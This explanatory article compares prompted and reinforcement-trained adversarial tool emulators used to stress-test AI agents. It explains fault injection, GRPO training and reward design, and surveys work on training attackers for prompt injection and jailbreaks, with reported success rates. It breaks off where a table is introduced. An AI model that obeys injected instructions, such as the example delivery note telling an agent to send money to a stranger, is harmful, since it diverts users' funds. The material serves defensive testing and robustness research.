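# Prompted versus reinforcement-trained adversarial tool emulators

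## What is an adversarial tool emulator?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their responses. A tool can be a search engine, a database, a payment service or any other software that takes a request and returns text. A tool emulator is another language model that stands in for the tool and writes the response to the agent's call. It usually imitates a working tool. An adversarial tool emulator instead writes responses that make the agent fail, so that developers can find the agent's weak points before release or train it to handle such responses.

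Developers can make a prompted emulator by instructing an existing model to cause trouble, without changing its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Or they can make a trained emulator by fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the agent fails.

Cooperative emulators exist largely because training on real tools requires someone to build and maintain each environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) replaced the tools of an airline desk, a shop and an office suite with OpenAI's o4-mini model. Its prompt contained the tool specifications, the expected response format, the interaction so far and one sample run. In one example, the agent requested a customer's details, which were not in the sample run, and o4-mini invented a profile that fitted the reservation under discussion.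 At the end of each run, o4-mini also scored the result as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Reinforcement learning with this emulator, without any real tool calls, modestly improved an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter agent's score on τ²-Bench, a test built from customer-service tasks, from 40.1 to 42.8.

A small model can do the same job. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one with 8 billion parameters in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, and they argue that factual accuracy matters little. An agent learning to use a weather tool has to pick the right tool, pass the right city and read the returned fields, and it can practise all of this on an invented forecast for Seattle. The argument is weaker when the emulator is adversarial, because a wrong record only tests the agent if somebody knows the right one.

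### One refund, four responses

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent for a refund on a pair of headphones. The shop allows one refund per order, within 30 days of delivery. The headphones arrived 12 days ago, but a human colleague refunded them yesterday, so the agent should decline.

The agent starts by calling an order-lookup tool with the order number. The emulator reads the call, the conversation so far and its own instructions, then writes a response. The agent reads that response and picks its next step, such as calling the payment tool or messaging the customer. This continues until the agent finishes, and a check then compares its actions with what the shop's rules required. A complete run like this is called a rollout.

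A normal response from the emulator contains the delivery date, the price and yesterday's refund, and a competent agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the emulator returns a timeout error instead, the agent has no record to consult. It should retry the lookup and, if that keeps failing, admit that it cannot check, and it fails if it issues a refund anyway.

The emulator could also return the record as it stood two days ago. Every field is present and well formed, the refund field is empty, and only the date in the "last updated" field shows that the record is old. An agent that overlooks the date refunds the customer twice. Or the record could be accurate except for the free-text delivery note, which contains an instruction for the agent to send money to a stranger's account.

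The timeout and the outdated record are faults, meaning responses that are missing, late, malformed, outdated or wrong but contain no planted instruction. The doctored delivery note is an injection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) defines prompt injection as adversarial instructions, embedded in external content, that hijack the agent's behaviour. To handle an injection, the agent must ignore the planted instruction but keep using the rest of the record, which holds data the task needs. A fault instead requires the agent to doubt the data or fetch it again.

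Some researchers group attacks with ordinary tool failures. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) list prompt injection as one of twelve types of "tool fault". Their results are a good reason to keep the two apart, because they suggest that an agent that resists planted instructions may still be quite poor at noticing bad data. They recorded real tool responses, replayed each run with exactly one response changed, and tested five agent configurations on ten scenarios per type. On average, the agents passed 10 of 10 prompt-injection scenarios, 8.6 of 10 timeouts and 5 of 10 cases of stale data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five presented the 2011 census figure as current. A simple retry rule raised the weakest agent from 3 to 10 passes on timeouts, but no remedy they tried raised it above 3 or 4 on stale data. The sample is small, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the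 stale-data cases themselves and call their findings on stale data a hypothesis.

An emulator also has to reproduce the differences between kinds of fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates loud faults, which show the agent an error message, from quiet ones, which the agent must infer. The timeout in the refund case is loud and the outdated record is quiet. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also classifies faults by how long they last. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it, a transient one clears by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, while a retry after a malformed output returns the same corruption. A program that injects faults can follow such a schedule exactly, but an emulator has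 to stay consistent with the history it reads. If it returns an old record on the first call and a fresh one on the second, it has produced an intermittent fault, even if none was requested.

### The two-player objective

A few symbols are enough to state the difference between the two methods exactly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), provides the notation for the agent, and the notation for the emulator follows the same pattern.

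- h is the history: everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- π(a | h) is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes action a after history h. An action is a tool call or a message.
- q(o | h, a; c, w) is the emulator, the probability that it returns response o to the call a after history h. Two things set this probability: the emulator's instructions c and its weights w.
- R is the task reward, 1 if the agent handled the whole task correctly and 0 if it did not.

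Write J(π, q) for the average of R over many rollouts of agent π with emulator q. With a reward of 1 or 0 this is just the agent's success rate. The agent's training raises J and the adversary lowers it:

max over π, min over q in Q, of J(π, q)

Q is the set of emulators whose responses stay within the rules of the environment. Without this restriction, an emulator could solve the problem by answering every lookup with a timeout. The refund agent's success rate would fall to zero, but the agent would learn nothing about refunds. In practice, a validity check enforces Q by rejecting responses that break the rules.

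The objective is older than language-model agents. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim while a second policy pushed at their bodies. The second policy's reward was the negative of the robot's. They trained the two policies in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. Two of their warnings also apply to tool emulators. A robot that trains against a fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's pushes, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing the task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still states the problem in the same max-min form.

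Such opposed rewards are called zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Rewards in work on injections are often not zero-sum. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) runs two separate checks on each rollout, one for whether the attack succeeded and one for whether the agent completed the user's task, and both can be positive. For example, an agent might refund the right customer and also leak the customer's card number. The formula above would count that rollout as a success unless R includes a term for the leak.

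The two methods differ in whether they change c or w. Prompting the emulator changes c and leaves w alone. Someone writes instructions that they expect to lower J. The instructions aren't guaranteed to do so, but a person or a program can revise them after seeing how the agent did. Training the emulator usually keeps c fixed and uses measured failures to determine how to change w. Tang and colleagues also use separate symbols for the model and its prompt. They make the agent's training harder as it improves by changing only the prompts and the grading criteria, while the model behind the environment stays fixed.

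### Where the adversary acts

In the formula, the emulator writes every response in full. This is the most power an adversary can have over a tool, because it can set every field of the order record. It also creates the greatest need for a validity check, because the record isn't based on a real order. The emulators of Li and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues also write full responses, but both cooperate with the agent.

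An adversary can instead edit part of a real response. The lookup runs against the shop's actual database, and the adversary changes the refund field or adds to the delivery note before the agent sees the result. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Attacker*, trained a model to do this to systems of several cooperating agents. They rewarded it when the whole system failed and let it alter up to three tool returns per run. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues is more limited, since it controls only the text at set points inside tool returns and can use each point once. Prompted models can also make such edits. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), one picks a tool response and turns it into an error, a partial result or an injection. Editing keeps the rest of the record true, so a reviewer can see exactly what changed.

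A third arrangement puts a frozen emulator between the adversary and the agent. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, studied injections in web pages, using a fixed model that predicts the next page after each click. Their trained adversary can only request that a notice appear, and the page model writes the next page with that notice in it. The adversary's output becomes part of c, so this is a prompted emulator whose prompts come partly from a trained adversary. The page model softens or drops implausible requests, which makes it a rough validity check. But it can also drop a button that the task needs, and Hashmi and colleagues do not verify that a task remains possible after the injection, so some of the failures they count may not be the agent's fault.

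Finally, the adversary can choose the task instead of changing the tool responses. In the refund example, it would write the customer's request and the state of the order, such as a return that straddles the 30-day limit. *SENTINEL* (2026) looks for recurring errors in an agent's failed rollouts and generates new tasks aimed at them. A task writer rewarded for every failure could write impossible tasks, and published systems mostly avoid that reward. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a task generator whose reward peaks when the agent succeeds about half the time. It is better described as a related method than as an adversarial emulator.

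The trained adversaries in Yan et al., Zhang et al. and Hashmi et al. all have less than full control of the response. Their results therefore apply only by analogy to a trained emulator that writes the whole response, and two of the three concern injections rather than faults.

### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model without examples of good responses. The model produces outputs and receives a reward for each, and training updates its weights to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely. An adversarial emulator receives its reward only when the rollout is complete, after the agent has read the emulator's output and finished the task. Until then, nobody can tell whether an outdated order record, for example, will fool the agent.

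A raw score is hard to use by itself. The agent may have failed because the response was clever, or because the task was so hard that the agent would have failed anyway. The update therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect in that situation. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average score as the baseline.

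In the refund agent example, the emulator writes eight different responses to the same order lookup, and the agent continues from each one to the end. The emulator's reward is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If two responses, both outdated records, cause a failure and the agent handles the other six, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successful responses lie 0.75 above it and the other six lie 0.25 below. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. GRPO divides each distance from the mean by the standard deviation to get the advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the update:

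- each of the two responses that caused a failure: 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each of the other six: −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two outdated records and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six responses, while a clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. The emulator is then slightly more likely to return an outdated record for a similar lookup. A prompted emulator that produced the same eight responses with the same results would not change unless someone added the results to its instructions.

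The division by eight follows *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). That paper trains models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce content it would normally refuse. Code that divides by seven, the usual correction for a sample, gives only slightly different values, about +1.62 and −0.54.

The fewer responses in a group that cause a failure, the larger the advantage each of them gets. If only one response in eight causes a failure, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight cause a failure, or none does, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal; Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of 1s, and it is largest when p is one half. Guo and colleagues show that, under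 mild assumptions, the strength of the agent's own learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), which is their argument for tasks of medium difficulty.

GRPO as first published also includes a KL penalty term, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the trained model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the model. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeekMath uses a coefficient of 0.04 and samples 64 outputs per question. Yan and colleagues use groups of eight outputs and keep the penalty. Others omit it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems.

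For an emulator, the reference copy is normally the model before adversarial training, which writes plausible order records. The penalty is large for gibberish, because the reference would almost never produce it, but it does much less to keep records truthful. An order record with one date changed is about as probable under the reference as the correct record, so the change adds little penalty. A separate validity check is needed to test whether the shop's system could have returned that date.

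## How does a prompted emulator make an agent fail?

A prompted emulator's weights never change, so its behavior depends entirely on its prompt. To cause a particular fault, it needs a prompt that contains the tool's specification, the arguments of the agent's call, the interaction history, the hidden state of the system behind the tool, and an instruction to cause the fault.

Two published emulators illustrate most of this. Li and colleagues used one, Simia, to replace an airline desk, a shop and an office suite. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the other to train agents on tasks with long chains of tool calls. Both emulators cooperate with the agent, so a developer who wants an adversarial one has to add the request for a fault.

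### What the prompt contains

The specification describes what the tool can do and what its responses look like. Simia's prompt for the office suite names the open application, lists the permitted actions with their formats, and requires a response with two fields, a success flag and a text describing the result. The PhGPO prompt gives the tool's name and a plain-language description. Its system prompt restricts the model, a fixed Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, to the tool's output, and a program strips any explanation the model adds anyway. Restricting the output is even more important for an adversarial emulator, because if its timeouts arrive as chatty paragraphs, the agent can learn to recognise the emulator instead of learning to handle timeouts. The specification should also include the tool's real error messages so that the model doesn't have to guess them.

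The emulator can use a call's arguments to check it for errors. Simia's office prompt instructs the model to do this first, and to return a failure if the agent used the wrong application, named an unknown action or left out a parameter. Failures like these are the agent's errors, not tool faults. If the refund agent mistypes the order number and the lookup finds nothing, the tool has worked correctly, whereas a timeout on a correct call is a tool fault. An adversarial emulator has to log the two kinds of failure separately, or its developers will attribute the agent's errors to the adversary.

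The history keeps the responses consistent with each other. Simia's emulator has a 60,000-token context, while the PhGPO simulator reads only a shortened record of recent calls. If the first order lookup drops out of that record, a later lookup may return a different price for the headphones.

The PhGPO simulator also caches its responses, keyed by the tool, the task, the user's request, the shortened history and the arguments, so two rollouts that open with the same call receive the same response. This saves calls to the model and makes training more stable, but in an adversarial version every rollout that opened with that call would get the same fault. A retry has a different key because the history now includes the first attempt, so the model writes a new response, and a fault meant to be permanent may disappear.

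The hidden state is the information the agent can discover only through its tool calls. Simia's office prompt has a slot for the task's underlying data. Its prompt for the airline and the shop instead contains a sample conversation, and the model copies matching results from it or invents reasonable ones. The PhGPO simulator has no separate data store, so the shortened history is its only memory.

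To return an outdated order record that omits yesterday's refund, the emulator needs information about that refund. If it makes up the order on the spot, it can return an empty refund field, but the agent hasn't missed a refund, because none took place.

Neither prompt contains an instruction to cause faults. The prompted model that alters tool responses in *GuardianAgentBench* is closer to what an adversarial emulator needs. A usable instruction must specify the type of fault, the call at which it starts, how long it lasts and which fields must stay true. For the refund case, the instruction could be to return the order as it stood two days ago, with the correct price and delivery date and a "last updated" field that shows the record's true age. If the agent requests a fresh copy, the emulator would return the current record. The task stays solvable because a careful agent can notice the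 old date and request the current record.

### Grading a rollout that contains a fault

The grader needs changing too. In Simia, the emulator also grades the agent, and for the office tasks it does so from the interaction history. Suppose the emulator has returned the outdated order and the agent has refunded the customer a second time. The history shows an order within the 30-day limit, an empty refund field and a refund, which looks like a success. The grader will probably make the same mistake as the agent unless it is also given the true record and a note about the fault.

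The reward in PhGPO would fail in the opposite direction. Li, Cai and colleagues add 0.5 to the agent's reward when a tool call executes properly and subtract 0.5 when it ends in an error or a timeout. This makes sense when bad calls cause the errors, but once the emulator injects timeouts, the agent loses reward for correct calls and could learn to avoid the lookup tool altogether.

### Adapting without new weights

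The simplest way to vary a fixed model's faults is to have a program choose the fault type instead of the model. The program draws a type from a list, inserts it into the prompt and records it for the grader. The developers can then control how often each type appears, but the draw doesn't take into account how the agent has performed so far.

A program can also produce the fault itself. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent in a simulated environment built on 50,011 tool descriptions. Fixed rules check each call and sometimes inject an error, such as a rate limit or a network failure. Otherwise, a valid call gets a stored response from a cache if one is available, or a new one from a response model. That model is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 fine-tuned on 241,949 real request-response pairs, so it isn't a prompted emulator in the strict sense,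 but the same rules would work with one.

The rules allow exact control over when and how often errors occur. Yue and colleagues set the error rate at 5% in the demonstrations from which the agent first learned. The demonstrations average 3.54 tool calls, so if the rate applies to each call, about one demonstration in six contains an injected error. The agent later beat much larger models on ToolBench, a test built on thousands of web services. It is unknown how much the injected errors contributed, because the ablations (repeat runs with one component removed) remove parts of the training and the reward but keep the errors.

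Unlike in the previous two arrangements, the agent's results affect what comes next in TRUSTEE, the system of Tang and colleagues. A fixed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fills every role except the agent's. It generates the task, simulates the user, writes the tool responses and grades the rollout as 1, 0 or −1. The only outside material is a collection of tool descriptions, and none of the tools has to run.

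A single number between 1 and 100 sets the difficulty. After each batch of 16 tasks, a program averages the rewards. It raises the difficulty by 3 if the average is above 0.5, lowers it by 3 if the average is below 0, and otherwise leaves it alone. The number controls five things:

- how many tools the agent can choose from, and how many calls the task should need
- how long the conversation should last
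- how much guidance the agent's own system prompt gives
- how expert the simulated user is, and how clearly the user writes
- how many criteria the grader applies

For example, at levels below 50 the user is an expert, from 50 to 99 a beginner, and at 100 a novice. Tasks at the same level would otherwise resemble each other, so for half of the tasks the program draws most of these settings at random from the range reached so far.

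Tang and colleagues trained three agents for 200 steps each. One was Qwen3-8B, which was also the emulator's starting model. Its score rose from 39.88 to 46.38 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool calling, and by about two points on each of five other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose from 32.12 to 35.62 on the multi-turn test but fell slightly on one of the others.

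A stronger emulator didn't reliably help. When Tang and colleagues replaced the emulator with a 397-billion-parameter model, the 8B agent scored only 41.25, while the 4B agent did a little better than before. They suspect the disappointing result was partly due to using a compressed version of the large model. Hiding the user's real goal from the emulator also lowered the 8B agent's score, from 46.38 to 43.00.

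The adjustment of difficulty accounts for most of the 8B agent's gain. With all five settings at their hardest from the start, the agent scored 41.50, only 1.62 points more than before training. It scored 27.38 with only the number of tools at its maximum, and 32.75 with only the user at the hardest level. Both scores are well below the untrained model's, so an environment that starts too hard can make an agent worse. This is a reason not to start training with an emulator that is as hostile as possible. However, fixing all five settings did less damage than fixing one, which is odd, so I would not rely on any single ablation.

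TRUSTEE shows that prompts alone can keep pace with an agent, but none of its five settings is a tool fault, so it doesn't show whether prompts can produce useful faults. An adversarial version could add fault severity as a sixth setting, with no faults at low levels, timeouts that clear on a retry at middle levels, and outdated records at high levels.

A developer can also put the agent's past failures into the prompt. Suppose the refund agent handled 19 of 20 timeouts correctly but acted on 12 of 20 outdated records. A program could add these results to the emulator's instructions and ask for variations on the outdated record, or just sample that fault more often. *SENTINEL* applies a similar idea to tasks. Some frozen attackers go further and query their target repeatedly before choosing an attack.

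Such a log goes out of date as the agent learns. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about errors collected before training. Its method takes the agent's failed tool calls as they occur, attaches an error message to each and has the agent try again several times, starting with the most recent failures. Moderate gaps between these correction rounds made little difference, but long gaps lowered the agent's scores. The experiment concerns the agent's training, not an emulator's prompt, but an agent that has learned to check dates will no longer fall for the outdated records in an old log.

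### Do tailored responses work better than generic ones?

A fixed program can return the same timeout message every time, using almost no compute. Using a language model instead makes sense only if responses written for the situation affect the agent differently than a fixed message does.

The same work by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gives the clearest comparison, between two versions of their method. In one, every failed call returned the same instruction to check the format, function name and parameters. In the other, an error simulator wrote a message about the particular mistake. The table shows the agents' percentage accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL, with ordinary GRPO as the baseline.

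| Agent | Ordinary GRPO | Fixed message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

Retrying with the fixed message added between 0.63 and 1.25 points, and tailoring the message added another 2.63 to 3.62. But on tasks where a needed function was missing, the smallest agent scored higher with the fixed message (21.00) than with the tailored one (18.50).

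These results apply only partly to adversarial emulators. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on about 2,000 error cases, so it is not a prompted emulator. It is meant to help the agent recover. It also sees the correct call, so a tailored message can contain information about the answer as well as the mistake. Two annotators judged 96 of 100 sampled messages free of such leaks, but the standard seems lenient, since the paper's own example of an acceptable message names the exact value that a parameter expects.

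Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with an emulator they had only prompted. They trained an agent on office tasks twice, once with the real software and once with o4-mini emulating it. Before training, the agent solved 57.8% of two-application tasks and 27.3% of three-application tasks. Training with the real software raised these figures to 60.8% and 28.6%, and training with the emulator raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

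The paper's explanation is that the real software returns short, fixed failure messages, while the emulator gives reasons. In its example, the emulator returned a message that an appointment overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent moved the appointment. This is a single case, and the explanation may not account for the whole gap. The example also shows the risk that a model that gives reasons will invent rules the real software doesn't have.

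Both experiments suggest that specific text changes what an agent learns from an error, but neither tested whether specific text is also better at misleading an agent. Quiet faults almost always need specific text. A timeout message can be the same for every order, but an outdated record has to match the order in question, so something must write it for that order.

### Where a fixed model falls short

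Most faults in these systems are easy for an agent to notice. Simia and TRUSTEE specify error messages for invalid calls, and the rules in *ParaAgent* inject rate limits and network failures. But the agents that Mazumder and Lia tested coped much better with timeouts than with stale data, so practice with timeouts alone would not address their larger weakness.

An emulator prompted for "a realistic fault" will probably produce mostly timeouts and server errors, because language models tend to write what was common in their training text about software failures. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, varies the wording more readily than the kind of fault. A person can supply a longer list of fault types, but then the emulator covers only what that person thought of.

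Training on a narrow set of tasks can also make an agent worse at others. Tang and colleagues tested Simia's released 8-billion-parameter agent. It scored 38.00 on airline tasks, compared with 24.00 for the original Qwen3-8B, but only 2.00 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, where the original scored 39.88. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The emulator may not be the main cause, because the agent had also learned from a large set of written examples, and a mismatch in the format of its tool calls could explain part of the drop.

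A fixed model also gets no feedback on which faults make the agent fail. If outdated records fool the agent, a prompted emulator will keep producing the same mix of responses unless a program records the results by fault type and changes the instructions.

TRUSTEE's feedback is coarser than such a record. Its average reward shows that the agent is struggling, but not whether the cause is the number of tools or the vague user, and all five settings change together. If fault severity were a sixth setting, a run of failures caused by long conversations would also make the faults milder.

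The third weakness is that a prompted emulator can lose track of state. Some tool calls, such as issuing a refund, change data, and every later lookup has to show the change. A prompted emulator usually has no database in which to record it, so each time it responds, it has to work out the current state from the original data and the history. Tang and colleagues trained mainly on tools that don't change state, and they say it is unknown whether language models can adequately simulate tools that do, such as flight booking or file writing. They also found that allowing longer conversations lowered the 8B agent's multi-turn score from 46.38 to 44.25, and they suggest that the emulator becomes unreliable over many turns.

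An adversarial emulator that loses track of state can introduce faults that aren't logged. Suppose the agent issues a correct refund, looks the order up again to confirm it, and receives a record without the refund. Nobody requested this fault, so it isn't in the log, and the grader may blame the agent for whatever it does next. Caching can cause the same error. If the cache key contains only the call, the second lookup returns the record stored before the refund. The key in PhGPO also includes recent history, which prevents this error until the refund is cut from the shortened history.

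One remedy is to keep the orders in an ordinary database and let the model edit only the responses. A program can then pass both the true record and the altered one to the grader. But someone has to build the database, which is the work that emulators were meant to save.

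## How is an emulator trained to make an agent fail?

The idea of training one language model to make another fail comes from work on chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that drew offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot. DeepMind had built the chatbot on Gopher, a language model that the researchers also used to write the questions. A smaller model, a classifier, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

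The researchers first used a prompted Gopher as the adversary. It wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned Gopher on those successful questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply with r = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with r = 0.99 earns 4.6. As a crude validity check, any output without a question mark received −3. The training loss combined a KL penalty, with weight α, and the reward term, with weight 1 − α.

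With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the rate of the prompted version. But 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the model had converged on one kind of hypothetical question. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human testers.

Training a tool emulator requires the same components, but each score requires a complete agent rollout, whereas a classifier can grade a chatbot's reply immediately.

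### The training loop

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the closest published loop. Their attacker, which OpenAI uses to test and train its own models, plants injections by editing a single tool response or a few files. It doesn't write every response in full, as a tool emulator would, but most of the steps carry over to faults. For the refund agent, the loop would look like this:

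1. Sample a task, such as the headphones refund, and run the agent until it makes the tool call that the developers want to attack, such as the order lookup. Save the state of the run at that point.
2. Have the emulator write several responses to the call, for example eight.
3. Run the validity check. A response that the shop's system could never have returned gets a fixed low reward and goes no further.
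4. Resume the agent from the saved point with each remaining response, and let it finish the task.
5. Compare the agent's actions with the true order, and give each response its reward.
6. Convert the rewards into advantages and update the emulator's weights. Then return to step 1 with a new task.

The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, although Wallace and colleagues train the agents in the same process.

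In AdvSim2Real, Hashmi and colleagues save a run by storing the agent's history, the simulated website's history, the action the agent was about to take, the number of actions it has left and the random seed. Two continuations from the same saved point can still differ because the servers that run the models add their own randomness.

One continuation per response is therefore a noisy test. If an outdated record misleads the agent half the time, a single continuation scores it as 1 or 0 by chance, while four continuations usually give a failure rate closer to the true one. More continuations require more agent runs. Eight responses with four continuations each take 32 runs for one update on one tool call.

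The developers also have to decide how low the reward for an invalid response should be. Wallace and colleagues give it 0, and Hashmi and colleagues give a malformed proposal −1. The choice affects the whole group, because GRPO compares each response with the others. Take eight responses of which two cause a failure, five are valid but harmless, and one is invalid:

- If the invalid response earns 0, it has the same advantage as the harmless ones, −0.58, and the two successful responses get +1.73.
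- If it earns −1, its advantage falls to −1.88. The harmless responses rise to −0.21, and the successful ones drop to +1.46.

A reward of −1 thus makes the emulator learn the rules of the environment faster and the attack a little more slowly.

A program can check an order record's format and length, but it is harder to check whether the shop could have returned that record or whether a careful agent could still do the task. Wallace and colleagues use both programs and language-model judges, and they assessed the checks by inspection. Hashmi and colleagues check only that a predicted page has some text, the structure of a page and most of the requested notice, so a page that has lost its submit button could pass.

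The loop above fixes the tool call in advance. Yan and colleagues instead let their adversary, Evo-Attacker, choose when to act against systems of several cooperating agents. At each turn, the model searches a memory of earlier successful attacks. It then decides whether to alter a tool return, search again or leave the return alone. Its reward is

R = (1 if the whole system fails, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × S

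where S is a term that penalises malformed outputs and edits beyond the limit of three.

Every decision in the run receives this same final reward, because nothing earlier in the run shows which decision mattered. When the agent fails, pointless edits therefore get the same credit as the edit that caused the failure. The credit for pointless edits should average out over many runs, but this takes more data than scoring one response at a time. The update covers only the tokens that the adversary wrote, not those from the tools and the agents.

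On a programming test, Evo-Attacker cut the success rate of one such system from 67.5% to 38.6%, while the best of four existing attacks cut it to 46.3%. Training on failures can therefore produce an effective adversary that works only through tool returns. The memory also contributed, so changes to the weights don't account for the whole difference. Neither term of the reward measures whether the system could still have succeeded.

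### Why early training gives little signal

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, and at the start of training there may be none. If each response has a probability f of causing a failure, the chance that a group of eight contains no failures is (1 − f)⁸. This is 92% at f = 1% and 74% at f = 3.7%, the success rate of Perez and colleagues' prompted questions. Even with 64 responses per group, about 53% of groups contain no failures at f = 1%.

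Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in training tool-using agents. In one recorded training run of AdvSim2Real, 178 of the 300 groups in the agent's first update had identical rewards.

Injections are especially prone to this problem. *Learning to Inject* explains that an injection succeeds only if the agent makes one particular tool call with the right arguments, which random attempts almost never achieve. An emulator of ordinary faults has an easier target because any task failure counts as a success.

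However, agents also fail on their own, which produces a misleading signal. Suppose the refund agent fails 10% of its tasks even when every tool works. If the emulator writes eight harmless responses, there is a 57% chance that at least one run fails. When exactly one fails, the harmless response in that run gets an advantage of +2.65. The error averages out over many groups, but the emulator may have little else to learn from early in training.

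The emulator can also learn to satisfy the reward's secondary terms instead of causing failures. Suppose none of eight responses causes a failure, and one is invalid and earns −1. The seven harmless responses then get an advantage of +0.38 and the invalid one −2.65, so the emulator learns to write valid, harmless order records. *SABER* (2026), which trains an adversary to mislead robots by editing their instructions, reports a similar result. Without supervised examples at the start of training, the adversary made fewer tool calls and smaller edits, but its attacks did not become more successful.

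#### Supervised examples first

Perez and colleagues fine-tuned their model on successful questions before reinforcement learning, and *SABER* also starts with supervised examples. A developer could do the same by collecting a prompted emulator's valid responses after which the agent failed. Fine-tuning on these raises f before the first GRPO update, but at first it limits the emulator to the faults that the prompted version produced. Perez and colleagues made only one pass through their examples to preserve variety, but the fine-tuned model's questions were still less varied than those of a model prompted with a few successful questions.

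#### Denser rewards

A dense reward distinguishes between attempts that all failed. In *Learning to Inject*, a second language model compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. The full reward is

R = α × (attack succeeded) + β × (user's task completed) + γ × (comparison score)

The weight γ changes during training so that the comparison guides learning early on but doesn't outweigh real successes later. With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a 58% attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template.

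A judge could compare two outdated records that both failed to fool the refund agent. The judge might prefer the one with an empty refund field to the one with no refund field, since a missing field looks suspicious. This is the judge's opinion, and the agent might react differently.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who train models to write jailbreaks, use several scores between 0 and 1, including one for how fully the target's reply meets the harmful objective and one for the quality of the attack prompt. They normalise each score within its group before adding them, because otherwise a score that varies little would hardly count. For example, if the failure scores in a group are 0 and 1 while the plausibility scores lie between 0.80 and 0.84, plausibility would have almost no effect on the differences between the sums.

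Separate normalisation also means that when no response causes a failure, plausibility alone determines which responses are reinforced. This keeps training going, but it rewards the emulator for producing convincing records whether or not they do any harm.

#### Stronger starting models

An attacker that starts from a better model causes more failures from the beginning of training. Wallace and colleagues start both their attacker and their agents from strong reasoning models. They also let the attacker try drafts on the agent before it submits a final version. In a test with an attacker that was prompted but not trained, revising drafts this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

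Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models altered to stop refusing requests did not automatically make good attackers. They first trained their own attackers on single-message attacks, then trained the resulting models on whole conversations. An emulator could likewise learn to corrupt one response before it learns to keep a fault consistent over several.

Another option is to start with an easier target. *Learning to Inject* describes an earlier method, RL-Hammer, that adds a weaker model to the environment because weaker models fail more often. But Bullwinkel and colleagues got more effective and more transferable attacks by training against a relatively strong target, so a weak agent may be useful only until the emulator starts to succeed.

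### Five rewards and three faults

Once failures are common enough to learn from, the reward determines which of them the emulator learns to cause. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of runs when every tool works, and consider three faults:

- A false record shows no refund and has today's date in the "last updated" field. Every later lookup returns the same record, so no agent could discover the truth. The agent's success rate is 0.
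- An outdated record shows no refund either, but its date reveals its age, and a request for a fresh copy returns the true order. The success rate is 0.5.
- A brief timeout clears on the first retry. The success rate is 0.9, the same as without a fault.

The outdated record is the most useful for training. A better agent would handle it, and this agent often doesn't.

In the table, p is the agent's success rate after the fault is added, s is the share of normally successful runs that fail with the fault, and p_h is the success rate with the fault when the agent also receives a hint.

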